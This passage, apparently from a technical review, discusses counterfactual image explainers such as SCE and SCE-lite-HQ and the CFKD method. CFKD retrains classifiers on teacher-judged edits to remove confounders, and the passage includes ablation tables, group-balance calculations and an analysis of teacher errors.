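Diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

It is 0% if both edits change the same things in the same proportions, and 100% if one changes only the background and the other changes only the square.

The 2026 paper replaces the sparsity formula with (√d − ‖Δ‖₁/‖Δ‖₂) / (√d − 1), where Δ has d entries, ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖Δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The paper also describes each image by only two numbers. With just the two brightness changes from the example, 0.6 and 0.03, the new formula gives 88%, so sparsity scores from the two papers are not comparable.

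### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), introduced in the same 2025 paper, keeps ACE's diffusion filter and adds three mechanisms.

SCE first trains a surrogate network to match the original classifier's predictions while discouraging abrupt changes in its output. The training images include adversarial examples and blends of two images with their labels blended to match, the target labels are slightly less than certain, and the network uses smoother activation functions. The search follows the surrogate's gradient, which helps it pass over small irregularities and cross flat regions where the original gradient gives almost no direction. It stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes.

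The second mechanism, the sparsifier, confines the edit by penalising the total change in the pixels and applying RePaint after every step. ACE applies RePaint only once, after the search, when restoring pixels may spoil an edit that worked. But confining the edit can slow the search. The method in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), for example, sets the gradient to zero outside a mask, so it needs more search steps.

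The third is a lock, which restricts the search for a second counterfactual to directions that differ from the first, both in the latent space and in the pixels. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the lock keeps the bow tie in place during the second search, and the sparsifier makes it likely that only the hat or only the background changes. SCE then groups similar edits from across the dataset and ranks the groups by the size of the change.

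Bender and colleagues removed the mechanisms one at a time on Square to find out what each contributes. All values are percentages, and Gain is the improvement after CFKD.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Without the diffusion filter | 48.5 | 41.4 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
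| Without the smooth surrogate | 2.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the sparsifier | 100.0 | 93.6 | 61.7 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
| Without the lock | 98.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 89.9 |

Removing the surrogate hurts performance the most, because the search then almost never reaches the other class. The perfect sparsity in that row is uninformative because it was measured only on the 2% of images that flipped. Without the diffusion filter, more than half of the flips do not transfer to the second classifier, as expected of adversarial examples.

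Removing the sparsifier lowers diversity slightly more than removing the lock does, probably because an unconfined edit changes the square and the background together, leaving nothing different for a second edit to change. Such an edit is also of little use for CFKD because it turns a dark square on a bright background into a bright square on a dark one, which only swaps one majority group for the other. In their 2025 paper on CFKD, Bender and colleagues describe this swap as a failure that SCE avoids.

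The lock adds only 3.5 points of Gain, perhaps because Square has a single confounder and one good edit per image already exposes it. This test does not measure how much the lock helps when a classifier has several confounders.

Results from a more realistic task also support the surrogate. Zeid and Bender compared several sources of gradients in a later version of SCE, using a CelebA classifier for blond hair. With the classifier's own gradients, the NAFR was 28.0% and the non-adversarial rate was 44.4%. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, raised these to 56.0% and 80.0%. The surrogate reached 72.0% and 86.7%, although diversity fell from 75.5% to 62.4%.

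### How much the explainer matters for CFKD

In October 2025, Bender and colleagues ran CFKD with each of the four explainers on three datasets, with a correlation parameter ρ of 0.96 and 1,000 images each. The table shows average group accuracy (AGA).

| Dataset | Uncorrected | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| CelebA Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
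| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

SCE is the only method that improves the classifier on all three datasets. On Camelyon17, no other method improves it, and DiME and FastDiME make it worse. On CelebA Smiling, ACE does almost as well as SCE.

Bender and colleagues attribute the failures to searches that do not converge, a lack of diversity and a bias towards features that cover few pixels. The bias would explain ACE's uneven results, since the confounder in CelebA Smiling is a small watermark and the one in Square is the entire background. The paper on explainer design provides more direct evidence by measuring how often an explainer's edits mainly change the background of a Square image, relative to how often the background dominates the classifier's prediction. SCE scored 104%, ACE 37%, FastDiME 7% and DiME 0%. ACE also flipped only 3.4% of the Square images in that test,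 so CFKD had hardly any counterfactuals to use.

The results for the weaker explainers vary widely between experiments. The next table compares their Gain on Square in three papers by Bender and colleagues. The middle column is calculated from the AGA values above, and the last column shows the mean and standard deviation of four runs.

| Explainer | June 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
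| ACE | 0.0% | 0% | 38.8% ± 38.8 |
| DiME | 9.3% | 0% | 69.1% ± 3.5 |
| FastDiME | −3.3% | 76% | 66.3% ± 7.4 |
| SCE | 93.4% | 89% | 90.6% ± 1.0 |

SCE performs best every time, and its result barely changes. The others are harder to judge. ACE's standard deviation is as large as its mean, as would happen if two of the four runs had zero Gain and the other two had a Gain of about 78%. DiME failed completely at first but later achieved a respectable result. A single run with one of these explainers is therefore weak evidence of what it can do, and the zeros from October 2025 probably overstate how badly ACE and DiME perform on Square.

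SCE's lead is smaller on tissue images when the confounder matches the label in every training image. In the June 2025 comparison, every tumour image in the Camelyon17 training set came from one hospital and every healthy image came from another. SCE's Gain there was 22.0%, compared with 16.3% for FastDiME and 7.0% for ACE.

### Edits that fool the measures

The 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues objects to most of the quality measures, including those its lead author helped introduce a year earlier, because they depend on neural networks or similar automatic descriptions of the image. Some adversarial patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. An edit of this kind changes the predictions of both the classifier and its imitator, so it counts as non-adversarial even though it means nothing to a person. If the edit also misleads the network that describes the images, it can score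 well on sparsity and diversity too.

Cruder tricks can also produce good scores on these measures. An explainer that ignored the original and always returned the same typical image of the target class would have a perfect NAFR. One that flipped a single easy image with a sparse edit and failed to flip the rest would have an excellent sparsity score.

SCE's edits of faces suggest that the problem is real. Bender and colleagues drew sixteen CelebA photographs at random and published all of each explainer's attempts to change the classifier's prediction of hair colour. SCE nearly always succeeded, but often by painting mask-like shapes and textures over the face. ACE and DiME flipped most of the predictions with changes that are hard to see, and FastDiME rarely flipped any. The 2025 paper had already shown similar edits to illustrate SCE's diversity. SCE changed the prediction for one smiling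 face to "not smiling" in two separate edits, one that covered the smile with heavy makeup and another that outlined the face in black but left the smile alone.

Results on this task show that the measures can be a poor guide to how useful an explainer is. SCE had a NAFR of 96.5% and a Gain of 23.4%. A newer method from the same group, which edits images along directions in a foundation model's representation and needs no gradients, had a NAFR of only 58.9% but a Gain of 35.5%. In Zeid and Bender's experiments on the same kind of classifier, DiME had a non-adversarial rate of 19.5% and a Gain of 21.7%, slightly higher than the Gain of an explainer with a rate of 100%.

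Bender and colleagues therefore look at Gain first, since it depends on accuracy on real images and training on meaningless edits should not improve the classifier. This is sensible, but Gain measures an explanation only indirectly. It also depends on the teacher and the retraining, and a few good counterfactuals may be enough for a large improvement on an easy dataset. The group calls Gain coarse and suggests a blinded study in which people would judge unselected counterfactuals from every method. For now, the judgment of SCE's faces comes from researchers presenting a competing method, although one of them, Bender, also led the work on SCE.

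According to the same paper, SCE's sparsifier and lock both work by protecting regions of the image, so they can separate a mouth from a watermark but not two features that occupy the same pixels. In Camelyon17, the hospital's stain colours the whole image, including any tumour. SCE's diversity on this dataset was 0% in the 2026 test, though the 2025 paper had reported 33.6% with a different way of describing the images.

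### Using a ready-made generator

All the diffusion-based explainers described so far need a generative model trained or adapted for the dataset. This takes a lot of compute, especially at high resolution, and the generator may also learn the confounder. CFKD needs images such as a dark square on a dark background, and a generator trained on few or none of them may not produce them well.

SCE-lite-HQ, which Zeid and Bender published in March 2026, uses existing models instead: Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM for tissue. Both work on a compressed version of the image, with an encoder to compress it and a decoder D to restore it. Starting from the compressed original z₀, the search tries to reduce

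β × ℓ(f̂(D(ẑ)), c′) + λ₁‖z_t − z₀‖₁ + λ₂‖z_t − z₀‖₂

The first term measures how far the smooth surrogate f̂ is from predicting the target class c′. The other two penalise distance from the original, and β, λ₁ and λ₂ control the balance between the terms. The estimate ẑ of the noise-free image is a one-step approximation like FastDiME's. The formula is simpler for Stable Diffusion 3 because the model moves between image and noise in a straight line. It predicts the direction v of that line, so ẑ = z_t − t × v.

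Two masks replace the sparsifier and the lock. During each search, one mask restores the original image wherever the edit has changed it little so far. During the search for a second counterfactual, the other mask protects the regions that the first counterfactual changed.

Zeid and Bender compared the new explainer with SCE on two confounded datasets:

| Dataset | Explainer | Non-adversarial rate | Diversity | Gain |
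|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA Blond | SCE | 98.9% | 45.6% | 15.0% |
| CelebA Blond | SCE-lite-HQ | 100.0% | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| Camelyon17 | SCE | 95.3% | 32.2% | 22.2% |
| Camelyon17 | SCE-lite-HQ | 75.8% | 38.9% | 47.9% |

The Gain on Camelyon17 more than doubles, even though fewer of the flips carry over to the second classifier. Zeid and Bender attribute this to the ready-made generator's varied training data, in contrast to a generator trained on a biased dataset. That is plausible, but the two explainers also differ in other ways, and no experiment changed only the generator. On a CelebA blond-hair classifier without an artificially strengthened confounder, SCE's specialised generator still gave the higher non-adversarial rate, 100% against 86.7%.

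The other advantage of SCE-lite-HQ is that it can edit photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At this size, its counterfactuals for "blond" revealed that a classifier was also using blue eyes, which often accompany blond hair. FastDiME's counterfactuals, made from a smaller version of the picture, did not show this. However, the evidence at full resolution consists of example images. The scores for CelebA come from pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, much smaller than Stable Diffusion 3 was designed for.

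## Retraining on judged counterfactuals, step by step

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) starts with a trained classifier (the student), a set of labelled images, an explainer, and a teacher who can judge the edited images. It needs no group labels, and nobody has to know the confounder in advance. In the version that Bender and colleagues published in 2023, each round has six steps:

1. Take an image x with label y and choose a target class other than y. With two classes there is only one choice.
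2. Run the explainer, which edits x until the student puts it in the target class.
3. Show the teacher both images. The teacher decides whether the causal feature changed.
4. If it did, the counterfactual is true and gets the target label. If not, it is false and keeps the label y.
5. Add the edited image to the training data with that label, and go on to the next image.
6. Retrain the student on the enlarged data and measure its feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true.

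The next round makes new counterfactuals for the retrained student, because the old ones show only what the earlier student relied on. After a set number of rounds, the user keeps the student with the highest feedback accuracy.

For example, if the student relies on the background, the explainer may change the student's prediction for a dark square to "bright" by darkening only the background. The teacher still labels the square "dark", so the image goes into the training data with that label.

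### Why the edit goes past the decision boundary

The loss function shows why the 2023 experiments continued each edit to a probability of 0.8 instead of stopping at the decision boundary, 0.5. Suppose the student gives an edited image a probability p of belonging to the target class. The usual training loss is −ln(1 − p) for a false counterfactual, which keeps its original label, and −ln p for a true one, which gets the target label. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of the target class, ln(p / (1 − p)), is p for a false counterfactual and p − 1 for a true one. The size of this slope determines how strongly the image influences the student when retraining begins.

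| Probability of the target class | Loss, false counterfactual | Slope | Loss, true counterfactual | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

At the boundary (0.5), true and false counterfactuals pull equally hard in opposite directions. At 0.8, a false counterfactual pulls four times as hard as a true one. It also forces a larger correction, because the boundary has to move some distance to put the image back in its original class, while the slightest shift is enough for an image at 0.5.

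By this reasoning 0.99 would be better still, but reaching it takes a longer search, which changes more of the image. Bender and colleagues chose 0.8 by trial as a compromise, to keep the edited image recognisably connected to the original.

### Which counterfactuals to keep

The versions of CFKD treat true counterfactuals differently. The 2023 version adds them to the training data. In the October 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues, the text describes adding both true and false counterfactuals, but the pseudocode adds only false ones. The paper's rule for an oracle teacher, a model that stands in for a person, matches the pseudocode because it discards any counterfactual that the student and the oracle put in the same class. Delzer and Bender state that they used only false counterfactuals. Their CFKD scores are identical to those in the October 2025 paper on all five datasets, so the published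 results probably come from runs without true counterfactuals.

In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) went back to adding both kinds. They applied CFKD to data in which one class is much rarer than the other.

| Version | Counterfactuals added | Images edited per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues, 2023, hair colour | true and false | 500 | up to 5, or up to 12 at α = 1 |
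| Bender and colleagues, 2023, follicles | true and false | 100 | 3 |
| Hackstein and Bender, 2025 | true and false | 1,000 | 1 |
| Delzer and Bender, 2026 | false only | all, with four edits each | 1 |

Delzer and Bender discard true counterfactuals because they tend to fall into groups that are already large. The explainer must turn any starting image into one that the student classifies as "bright", which for a student that relies on the background means an image with a dark background. If the square is still dark, the counterfactual is false and belongs to a group of 10 images, but if the square has become bright too, the counterfactual is true and joins the 490 bright squares on dark backgrounds.

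This holds only as far as the student depends on the confounder. The watermark classifier described earlier changed its prediction when the explainer added a smile to an unsmiling face and left the faint watermark alone. This was a true counterfactual in a minority group, since few smiling faces have faint watermarks. Discarding it loses a rare kind of image, though the student already classified it correctly. True counterfactuals should become more common as the student improves, because a student that uses the square will change its prediction when only the square changes. The argument for discarding them is therefore strongest in the first round.

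### How far the groups even out

If the explainer makes one counterfactual for every majority image in the skewed Square data and changes only the background each time, each majority group of 490 adds 490 images to the minority group of the same class. If only 60% of the majority images yield a false counterfactual, each minority group gains 294. The last row of the table assumes that the other 40% yield true counterfactuals that change both the square and the background, and that the user adds these too.

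| | Dark square, bright background | Dark square, dark background | Bright square, bright background | Bright square, dark background | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 | 0.96 |
| All yield false counterfactuals | 490 | 500 | 500 | 490 | −0.01 |
| 60% do, the rest discarded | 490 | 304 | 304 | 490 | 0.23 |
| 60% do, the rest true and added | 686 | 304 | 304 | 686 | 0.39 |

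Classes and backgrounds remain balanced in every row, so ρ = 2α − 1 still applies. In the third row, for example, 980 of 1,588 images follow the usual pattern, which gives α = 0.617 and ρ = 0.23. Adding the true counterfactuals undoes part of the correction.

The same count explains how CFKD can work at α = 1, where the groups contain 500, 0, 0 and 500 images. False counterfactuals fill the two empty groups. At α = 0.98, the new images also add variety, because the student trains on hundreds of squares that differ in position and brightness instead of the same eight training images in each minority group.

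This idealised calculation ignores the 20 minority images, failed edits and mistakes by the teacher. It also treats the background as either dark or bright. The explainer stops as soon as the edit changes the student's prediction, so an edited background may be only just dark enough to count as dark, and the new group may look different from real images of the same kind.

The number of edits per image also affects the balance between groups. Delzer and Bender made four edits per image. If about a quarter of these were false counterfactuals, the groups would be equal in size. If all four were, each minority group would grow to 1,970 images and ρ would be −0.60, a fairly strong correlation in the opposite direction. The lock in their explainer, SCE, makes this unlikely when there is a single confounder. Delzer and Bender also argue that a false counterfactual is useful even outside the minority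 groups, because it shows where the student and teacher disagree.

In the asymmetric datasets, removing the correlation between class and confounder creates a class imbalance. In Square, nearly all false counterfactuals should come from the 490 bright squares on bright backgrounds. If each of these images yields one, the groups change from 250, 250, 490 and 10 to 250, 250, 490 and 500. The correlation is then almost zero, but there are nearly twice as many bright squares as dark ones. Any trace the generator leaves in its images would also become a clue to the class "bright". Neither problem seems serious in general, since CFKD improved the classifiers on three of the four asymmetric datasets. It failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

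### In what sense this is distillation

In machine learning, distillation usually means training a small network to imitate a large one. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, describe the standard method. The teacher computes a score z_i for each class, and a softened version of its probabilities is

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. With scores of 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, and 73% and 27% at T = 4. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ_i q_i log(q_i / r_i), which is zero when the student's probabilities r_i match the teacher's.

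Copying outputs in this way does not ensure that the student uses the same features as the teacher. If every dark square in the data sits on a bright background, a student can reproduce an excellent teacher's answers by looking at the background. Wu and colleagues observed this in an experiment with strings of bits. The label depended on a hard calculation over some of the bits, and a much easier calculation over other bits often gave the same answer. The teacher had learned only the hard calculation. Its students learned it too, but they took longer when the two calculations agreed more often. When the two agreed in every training example, the students never learned it.

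CFKD avoids this by comparing the student and teacher on counterfactuals, which are images the explainer produces so that the student assigns them to a new class. The teacher then judges whether the new class is correct. Each false counterfactual shows where the student's boundary is wrong, and retraining moves the boundary towards the teacher's. Bender and colleagues chose the name for this reason. They expected that over more rounds the student would decide more like the teacher and feedback accuracy would approach 100%.

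Wu and colleagues similarly define a successful transfer of knowledge as one where student and teacher give the same outputs when someone changes the factors behind an image, such as an object's shape or background. They needed synthetic data to make such changes exactly. CFKD approximates these changes with a generative model and uses the student's responses to determine which factor to change.

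The teacher in CFKD also provides much less information per image, one verdict instead of a probability for every class, so a person can act as the teacher. The teacher can be any size relative to the student, as long as it doesn't share the student's fault.

Counterfactuals can also be used for ordinary distillation, which has a different aim from removing a confounder. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) uses them to transfer a large language model's abilities to a smaller one with few training examples.

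### Retraining the last layer or the whole network

The pseudocode doesn't specify how much of the network to change when retraining the student. Delzer and Bender say the user can either fine-tune the existing student or train a new one from scratch. They fine-tuned only the last layer of the existing student, for up to 20 passes over the enlarged data. In a ResNet-18 with two classes, this layer has 1,026 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters. It combines 512 features extracted by the earlier layers, so retraining it can change how much each feature counts but cannot create new features.

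Whether this is enough depends on what the earlier layers have learned. Delzer and Bender discuss this question for another method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on a small set with groups of equal size. On Square, DFR raised average group accuracy (AGA) only from 51.1% to 52.1%. One explanation they offer is that information about simple features such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers, which DFR does not retrain.

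The paper's own result for CFKD counts against this explanation. CFKD started from the same student, also changed only the last layer, and reached 94.5%, so the features needed to read the square must already have been available to that layer. DFR instead lacked suitable data. It had only 32 images, eight from each group, and the student had already memorised nearly all of them, leaving almost no error to learn from. Counterfactuals provide that error because they are new images that the student gets wrong.

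A student whose earlier layers had discarded the causal feature would need more than its last layer retrained. Neither the 2023 paper nor the later ones compare last-layer and deeper retraining on the same counterfactuals, so it is unknown how much restricting CFKD to the last layer reduces performance.

### One round or several

Delzer and Bender ran a single round. They report that one round is usually enough for a marked improvement and that each further round helps less. They also wanted to limit computing time, since CFKD already took the most of any method in their comparison.

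The 2023 experiments on hair colour used more rounds with fewer counterfactuals in each. The training data there consisted of 16,000 photographs, so a round of 500 counterfactuals could barely change the balance. At α = 1, the groups start at 8,000, 0, 0 and 8,000. If all 500 counterfactuals were false, ρ would fall only to 0.94 after the first round. After the maximum of twelve rounds it would still be 0.45:

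ρ = (16,000 − 6,000) / 22,000 = 0.45

Yet the corrected classifiers came much closer to the oracle's accuracy on test images without the link. Unless the retraining gave counterfactuals extra weight, CFKD evidently does not need to balance the groups completely. This makes sense because a student that relies on the confounder gets every false counterfactual wrong, and these images account for much of the remaining error.

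Several rounds also allow the edits to track changes in the student. If the first round reduces the student's reliance on one confounder but it then relies more on another, only new counterfactuals will reveal this. A single large batch, like Delzer and Bender's, depends on the explainer finding all the important features at once.

### How the follicle classifier changed

The follicle classifier that prompted this research went through three rounds of 100 counterfactuals. Bender and colleagues acted as the teacher because they had no model that could reliably tell primordial from growing follicles without using size. Afterwards, the explainer tried to make growing follicles primordial by removing granulosa cells, instead of changing only their size.

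Even if all 300 counterfactuals were false and came equally from both classes, they would have lowered the correlation between size and stage only from about 0.62 to 0.35, based on the group sizes in the later version of the dataset. As with hair colour, the student's behaviour seems to have changed well before the data were balanced.

The only evidence from this first experiment is a few example images. Bender and colleagues concluded from them that the classifier had lost much of its reliance on size, but gave no accuracy figures because they had no follicle data in which size and stage were unrelated. Their October 2025 paper reports accuracy from a new experiment on the same task. AGA rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, and the published counterfactuals again shifted from changing size to changing granulosa cells. Delzer and Bender report the same final AGA, with worst group accuracy rising from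 48.1% to 66.7%, so the corrected classifier still misclassified a third of the images in its weakest group. Their test set had only about 150 follicles, so a few images could change that figure considerably.

### Several confounders at once

Real datasets often have more than one confounder, which is a serious problem for methods based on group labels. Two classes and two confounders with two values each make eight groups, and each additional two-valued confounder doubles the number. If two confounders independently follow the label in 98% of the images, both contradict it in only 0.04%, so a dataset of 1,000 images would probably contain no such image.

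Bender and colleagues claim in their October 2025 paper that scaling CFKD to several confounders is "no problem". One of SCE's edits might change the watermark and another might change the background, and the teacher can reject both without knowing how many confounders there are. Delzer and Bender agree, but describe this as a theoretical advantage.

A simple count suggests that one round would do less for several confounders than for one. Suppose k confounders all match the label perfectly, and every image yields one false counterfactual for each of them. A given confounder then contradicts the label in one of every k + 1 images, so

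α = k / (k + 1) and ρ = (k − 1) / (k + 1)

ρ falls to 0 with one confounder, 0.33 with two and 0.5 with three. A student that combines two confounders may also make the same prediction when only one changes. The explainer would then have to change both, but SCE favors small edits. More rounds or more edits per image might solve both problems.

Each experiment varied and measured only one confounder, so the effect of several interacting confounders remains an open question, as Delzer and Bender acknowledge. Some of their datasets probably contained other confounders, such as background colours linked to hair colour by chance, but the datasets had no labels for these, so the experiments could not measure whether CFKD removed them.

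The October 2025 paper offers indirect evidence that CFKD removes unknown confounders. CFKD improved classifiers even when ρ was 0, meaning the known confounder carried no information about the label. Bender and colleagues infer that at least some of this improvement came from removing confounders they hadn't identified. That is possible, but the oracle teacher had learned from a larger dataset than the student, so new images with its labels could improve a student trained on 1,000 images even if the student had no particular confounder to unlearn. A more direct test would use two known confounders and measure accuracy in all eight groups.

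### More than two classes

A counterfactual moves an image from one class to a single other class. With C classes, each image has C − 1 possible targets, so covering them all takes nine times as many edits for ten classes as for two. With ten classes and four edits per target, 1,000 images would need 36,000 counterfactuals. At ACE's speed of about 0.03 images per second, generating them would take about two weeks on one graphics processor. Delzer and Bender warn that the computation required could quickly become prohibitive.

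The algorithm requires only one target class per image, which would limit the work. But ten classes have 90 ordered pairs, so 1,000 images would provide only about 11 edits per pair, and a confounder that links two particular classes could easily go unnoticed.

With more than two classes, the teacher's verdict also becomes ambiguous, because an edited image that does not belong to the target class no longer has to belong to the original one. It might belong to a third, and the 2023 rule would then give it the wrong label. Hackstein and Bender's version, in which the teacher names the correct class, would avoid this.

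All the experiments in these papers use two classes. The bowel tissue dataset in the 2023 paper has nine, but Bender and colleagues used only two.

### When one class is rare

Hackstein and Bender argue that a rare class invites confounders even if nobody introduces one. Imagine a feature that has nothing to do with the label and is present in half of all images. The probability that it has the same value in all n images of the rare class is

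2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1 − n)

If a feature is present in half of all images, the chance that it is the same in every image of the rare class is 1 for a single image, 1/2 for two and about 0.002 for ten. But an image has many such features, and among 1,000 independent ones, about two would be the same in all ten images by chance. Images of the common class can expose the coincidence, because only about half of them will have the feature. But a very large common class causes another problem, because training then concentrates on that class.

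They tested CFKD on classifying smiling, the sex of the person in the photograph and tumour tissue, with 100 or 200 images of the rare class and up to 30 times as many of the other. The student had already trained on batches with equal numbers from both classes. The table gives its F1 score before and after one round of CFKD. F1 combines the share of images assigned to the rare class that belong there with the share of that class's images that the student finds.

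| Images of the rare class | Common images per rare one | Smiling | Sex | Tumour tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 77.6 → 89.6 | 80.1 → 88.1 | 87.8 → 92.0 |
| 100 | 30 | 81.3 → 88.4 | 82.2 → 87.0 | 86.8 → 91.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 85.0 → 88.0 | 88.4 → 92.1 | 92.7 → 93.6 |
| 200 | 30 | 87.3 → 88.7 | 89.1 → 90.2 | 91.5 → 91.5 |

CFKD also scored higher than focal loss in all twelve cases. Focal loss is a common remedy for rare classes that gives less weight to images the classifier already gets right with confidence. The improvement is largest with 100 images of the rare class and nearly disappears with 200 images and a ratio of 30.

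Hackstein and Bender attribute the improvement to the removal of chance confounders, but the true counterfactuals could explain much of it. At a ratio of 10, about 909 of 1,000 randomly chosen images belong to the common class, so the explainer alters them towards the rare class. Each true counterfactual then gives the student a new image of the rare class, labelled by a teacher trained on better data. Their formula also fits the experiment only loosely. No unrelated feature is likely to be the same in all 100 images, though weaker coincidences remain possible. Repeating the experiment with only the false counterfactuals would help separate the two explanations.

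## Who judges the counterfactuals, and when to stop

Every label that CFKD adds to the training data depends on a teacher's judgment of whether the causal feature changed. Feedback accuracy, the score used to choose which version of the student to keep, depends on the same judgment. The teacher can be a person, a second neural network or a simple formula, and each makes different mistakes.

### Four kinds of teacher

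| Teacher | Input | Decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person judging pairs | Original and edited image | Did the causal feature change? | One verdict per edit |
| Person marking clusters | Plot with similar edits close together | Which clusters are false? | Less work, but one mistake affects many edits |
| Oracle model | Edited image only | Which class is it in? | Training data without the confounder's link to the label |
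| Mask rule | Pixel changes and a mask of the causal region | Is most of the change inside the region? | A mask for every image |

A person judging pairs uses a web page that shows each original next to its counterfactual, with a button for each verdict. In 2023, Bender and colleagues described this kind of human teacher as precise but slow. At ten seconds per pair, judging the 300 edits in their follicle experiment would take 50 minutes. For most of their datasets, Delzer and Bender edited 1,000 images four times each, which would take a person about 11 hours per dataset to judge.

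The cluster teacher reduces this work by applying the idea behind SpRAy to edits instead of heatmaps. It computes the difference between the latent vectors of each image and its counterfactual, then uses t-SNE to plot these differences in two dimensions so that similar edits lie close together. The expert draws boxes around the clusters of false counterfactuals. All other edits count as true, including those in any false cluster the expert overlooks. Bender and colleagues warn that the clusters may be less accurate when the student uses many different wrong strategies or when the generator's latent space mixes features. Their 2026 method, which edits images along fixed directions, needs only one verdict per direction.

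The oracle is a network trained for the same task on data in which the confounder does not predict the label. It classifies the edited image x′ without using the original. Under the October 2025 rule of Bender and colleagues, CFKD discards x′ if the oracle and the student agree, and otherwise adds it with its original label. Delzer and Bender instead add x′ if the oracle's prediction matches the original label. With two classes, the rules differ only when an edit fails to change the student's prediction. If both networks predict the original class, the first rule discards the image and the second adds it. The added label is correct, but the student has little to learn from it.

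The mask rule needs no second network. Bender and colleagues give each pixel i a value M_i of +1 if it belongs to the causal region and −1 if it does not, and then compute

s = Σ_i M_i × |x_i − x′_i|

The counterfactual counts as true if s is positive, meaning that most of the change is inside the causal region, and false if s is negative. Suppose the square in a Square image covers 64 of the 4,096 pixels. Brightening it by 0.5 contributes 64 × 0.5 = 32 to s. But if the edit also shifts the other 4,032 pixels by 0.01 each, they contribute about −40, and the counterfactual counts as false even though the edit did change the square. The rule therefore works best with an explainer that leaves most of the image unchanged.

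It also measures where an image changed but not whether the label should change. Raising the square's brightness from 0.2 to 0.4 gives a positive s, although the square is still dark. The rule cannot separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as a stain and the tumour it colours.

### Two comparisons of teachers

In 2023, Bender and colleagues compared the oracle with both kinds of human teacher on hair colour, with image brightness as the confounder and α = 1. All three behaved similarly. This is encouraging for the cluster teacher, because judging clusters takes much less work than judging every pair. However, the task may have been too easy to reveal differences between the teachers. If the student relies almost entirely on brightness, most edits in the first round should be false, and even a teacher who rejected everything would usually be right.

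The October 2025 comparison by Bender and colleagues used Square with ρ = 0.6, so background and label followed the usual pattern in 80% of the training images. After one round of CFKD, the oracle, a person and the mask rule all improved the student, the oracle most. A fourth teacher, which kept or discarded each edit at random, reduced the student's performance to chance. This control would have shown little at ρ = 0.96, where the uncorrected student is already near chance, at 51.1%.

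Bender and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more images. The experiment shows that bad verdicts can ruin a student, but it is a weaker test of what the extra images contribute, because the random teacher also introduces wrong labels. Neither comparison included a useful control, a teacher who rejects every edit so that every counterfactual keeps its original label. When the student relies heavily on the confounder, such a teacher might do nearly as well as an informed one in the first round.

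If CFKD adds only the counterfactuals that the teacher rejects, a false one gets the right label even when the teacher rejected it by chance, so wrong labels can come only from true counterfactuals. The random teacher's failure therefore suggests either that many of the edits were true, meaning that the student already used the square to a considerable extent, or that this experiment added both accepted and rejected counterfactuals and labelled them according to the random verdicts.

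### What a wrong verdict does

In the earlier example of a dark square on a bright background, the explainer darkens only the background and the student then predicts "bright". If the teacher mistakes this false counterfactual for a true one, the version of CFKD that adds only false counterfactuals leaves out a useful image. The 2023 version adds the image with the label "bright", which reinforces the link between dark backgrounds and bright squares.

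The opposite mistake adds a wrong label in both versions. Suppose the explainer brightens only the square, and the teacher wrongly rejects the edit. The new training image shows a bright square on a bright background with the label "dark". This label contradicts the causal feature and supports the background rule, since most bright backgrounds in the training data appear with dark squares.

| Teacher's mistake | Only false counterfactuals added | Both kinds added (2023) |
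|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false counterfactual | Useful image lost | Wrong label that reinforces the confounder |
| Rejects a true counterfactual | Wrong label | Wrong label |

The mistakes also differ in how strongly they affect the student at first. At the 2023 version's target probability of 0.8, an edit that keeps its original label initially affects the student four times as strongly as one that gets the target label, so one correctly rejected false counterfactual balances four wrongly accepted ones when retraining begins. This advantage shrinks as training continues. If a share e of many similar false counterfactuals get the target label, the loss on these images is lowest when the student gives the target class probability e, so it will then classify them correctly only if e is below one half.

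When the teacher wrongly rejects a true counterfactual, that edit also has the stronger effect, but in the wrong direction. This mistake becomes more common as the student improves, because more of the edits are true. The table shows what happens when CFKD adds only rejected edits and the teacher misjudges 10% of true edits and 10% of false ones.

| False counterfactuals among 1,000 edits | Correct labels added | Wrong labels added | Share of added labels that are wrong |
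|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 1% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The 2023 version adds all 1,000 images, so 10% of its new labels are wrong in every row. Adding only false counterfactuals is therefore safer at the start but riskier later. Wrong labels become a problem sooner when the teacher is less accurate. The five ophthalmologists in the retinal-imaging study misjudged 22% of the edited photographs. At that error rate, the last row would have 78 correct labels and 198 wrong ones.

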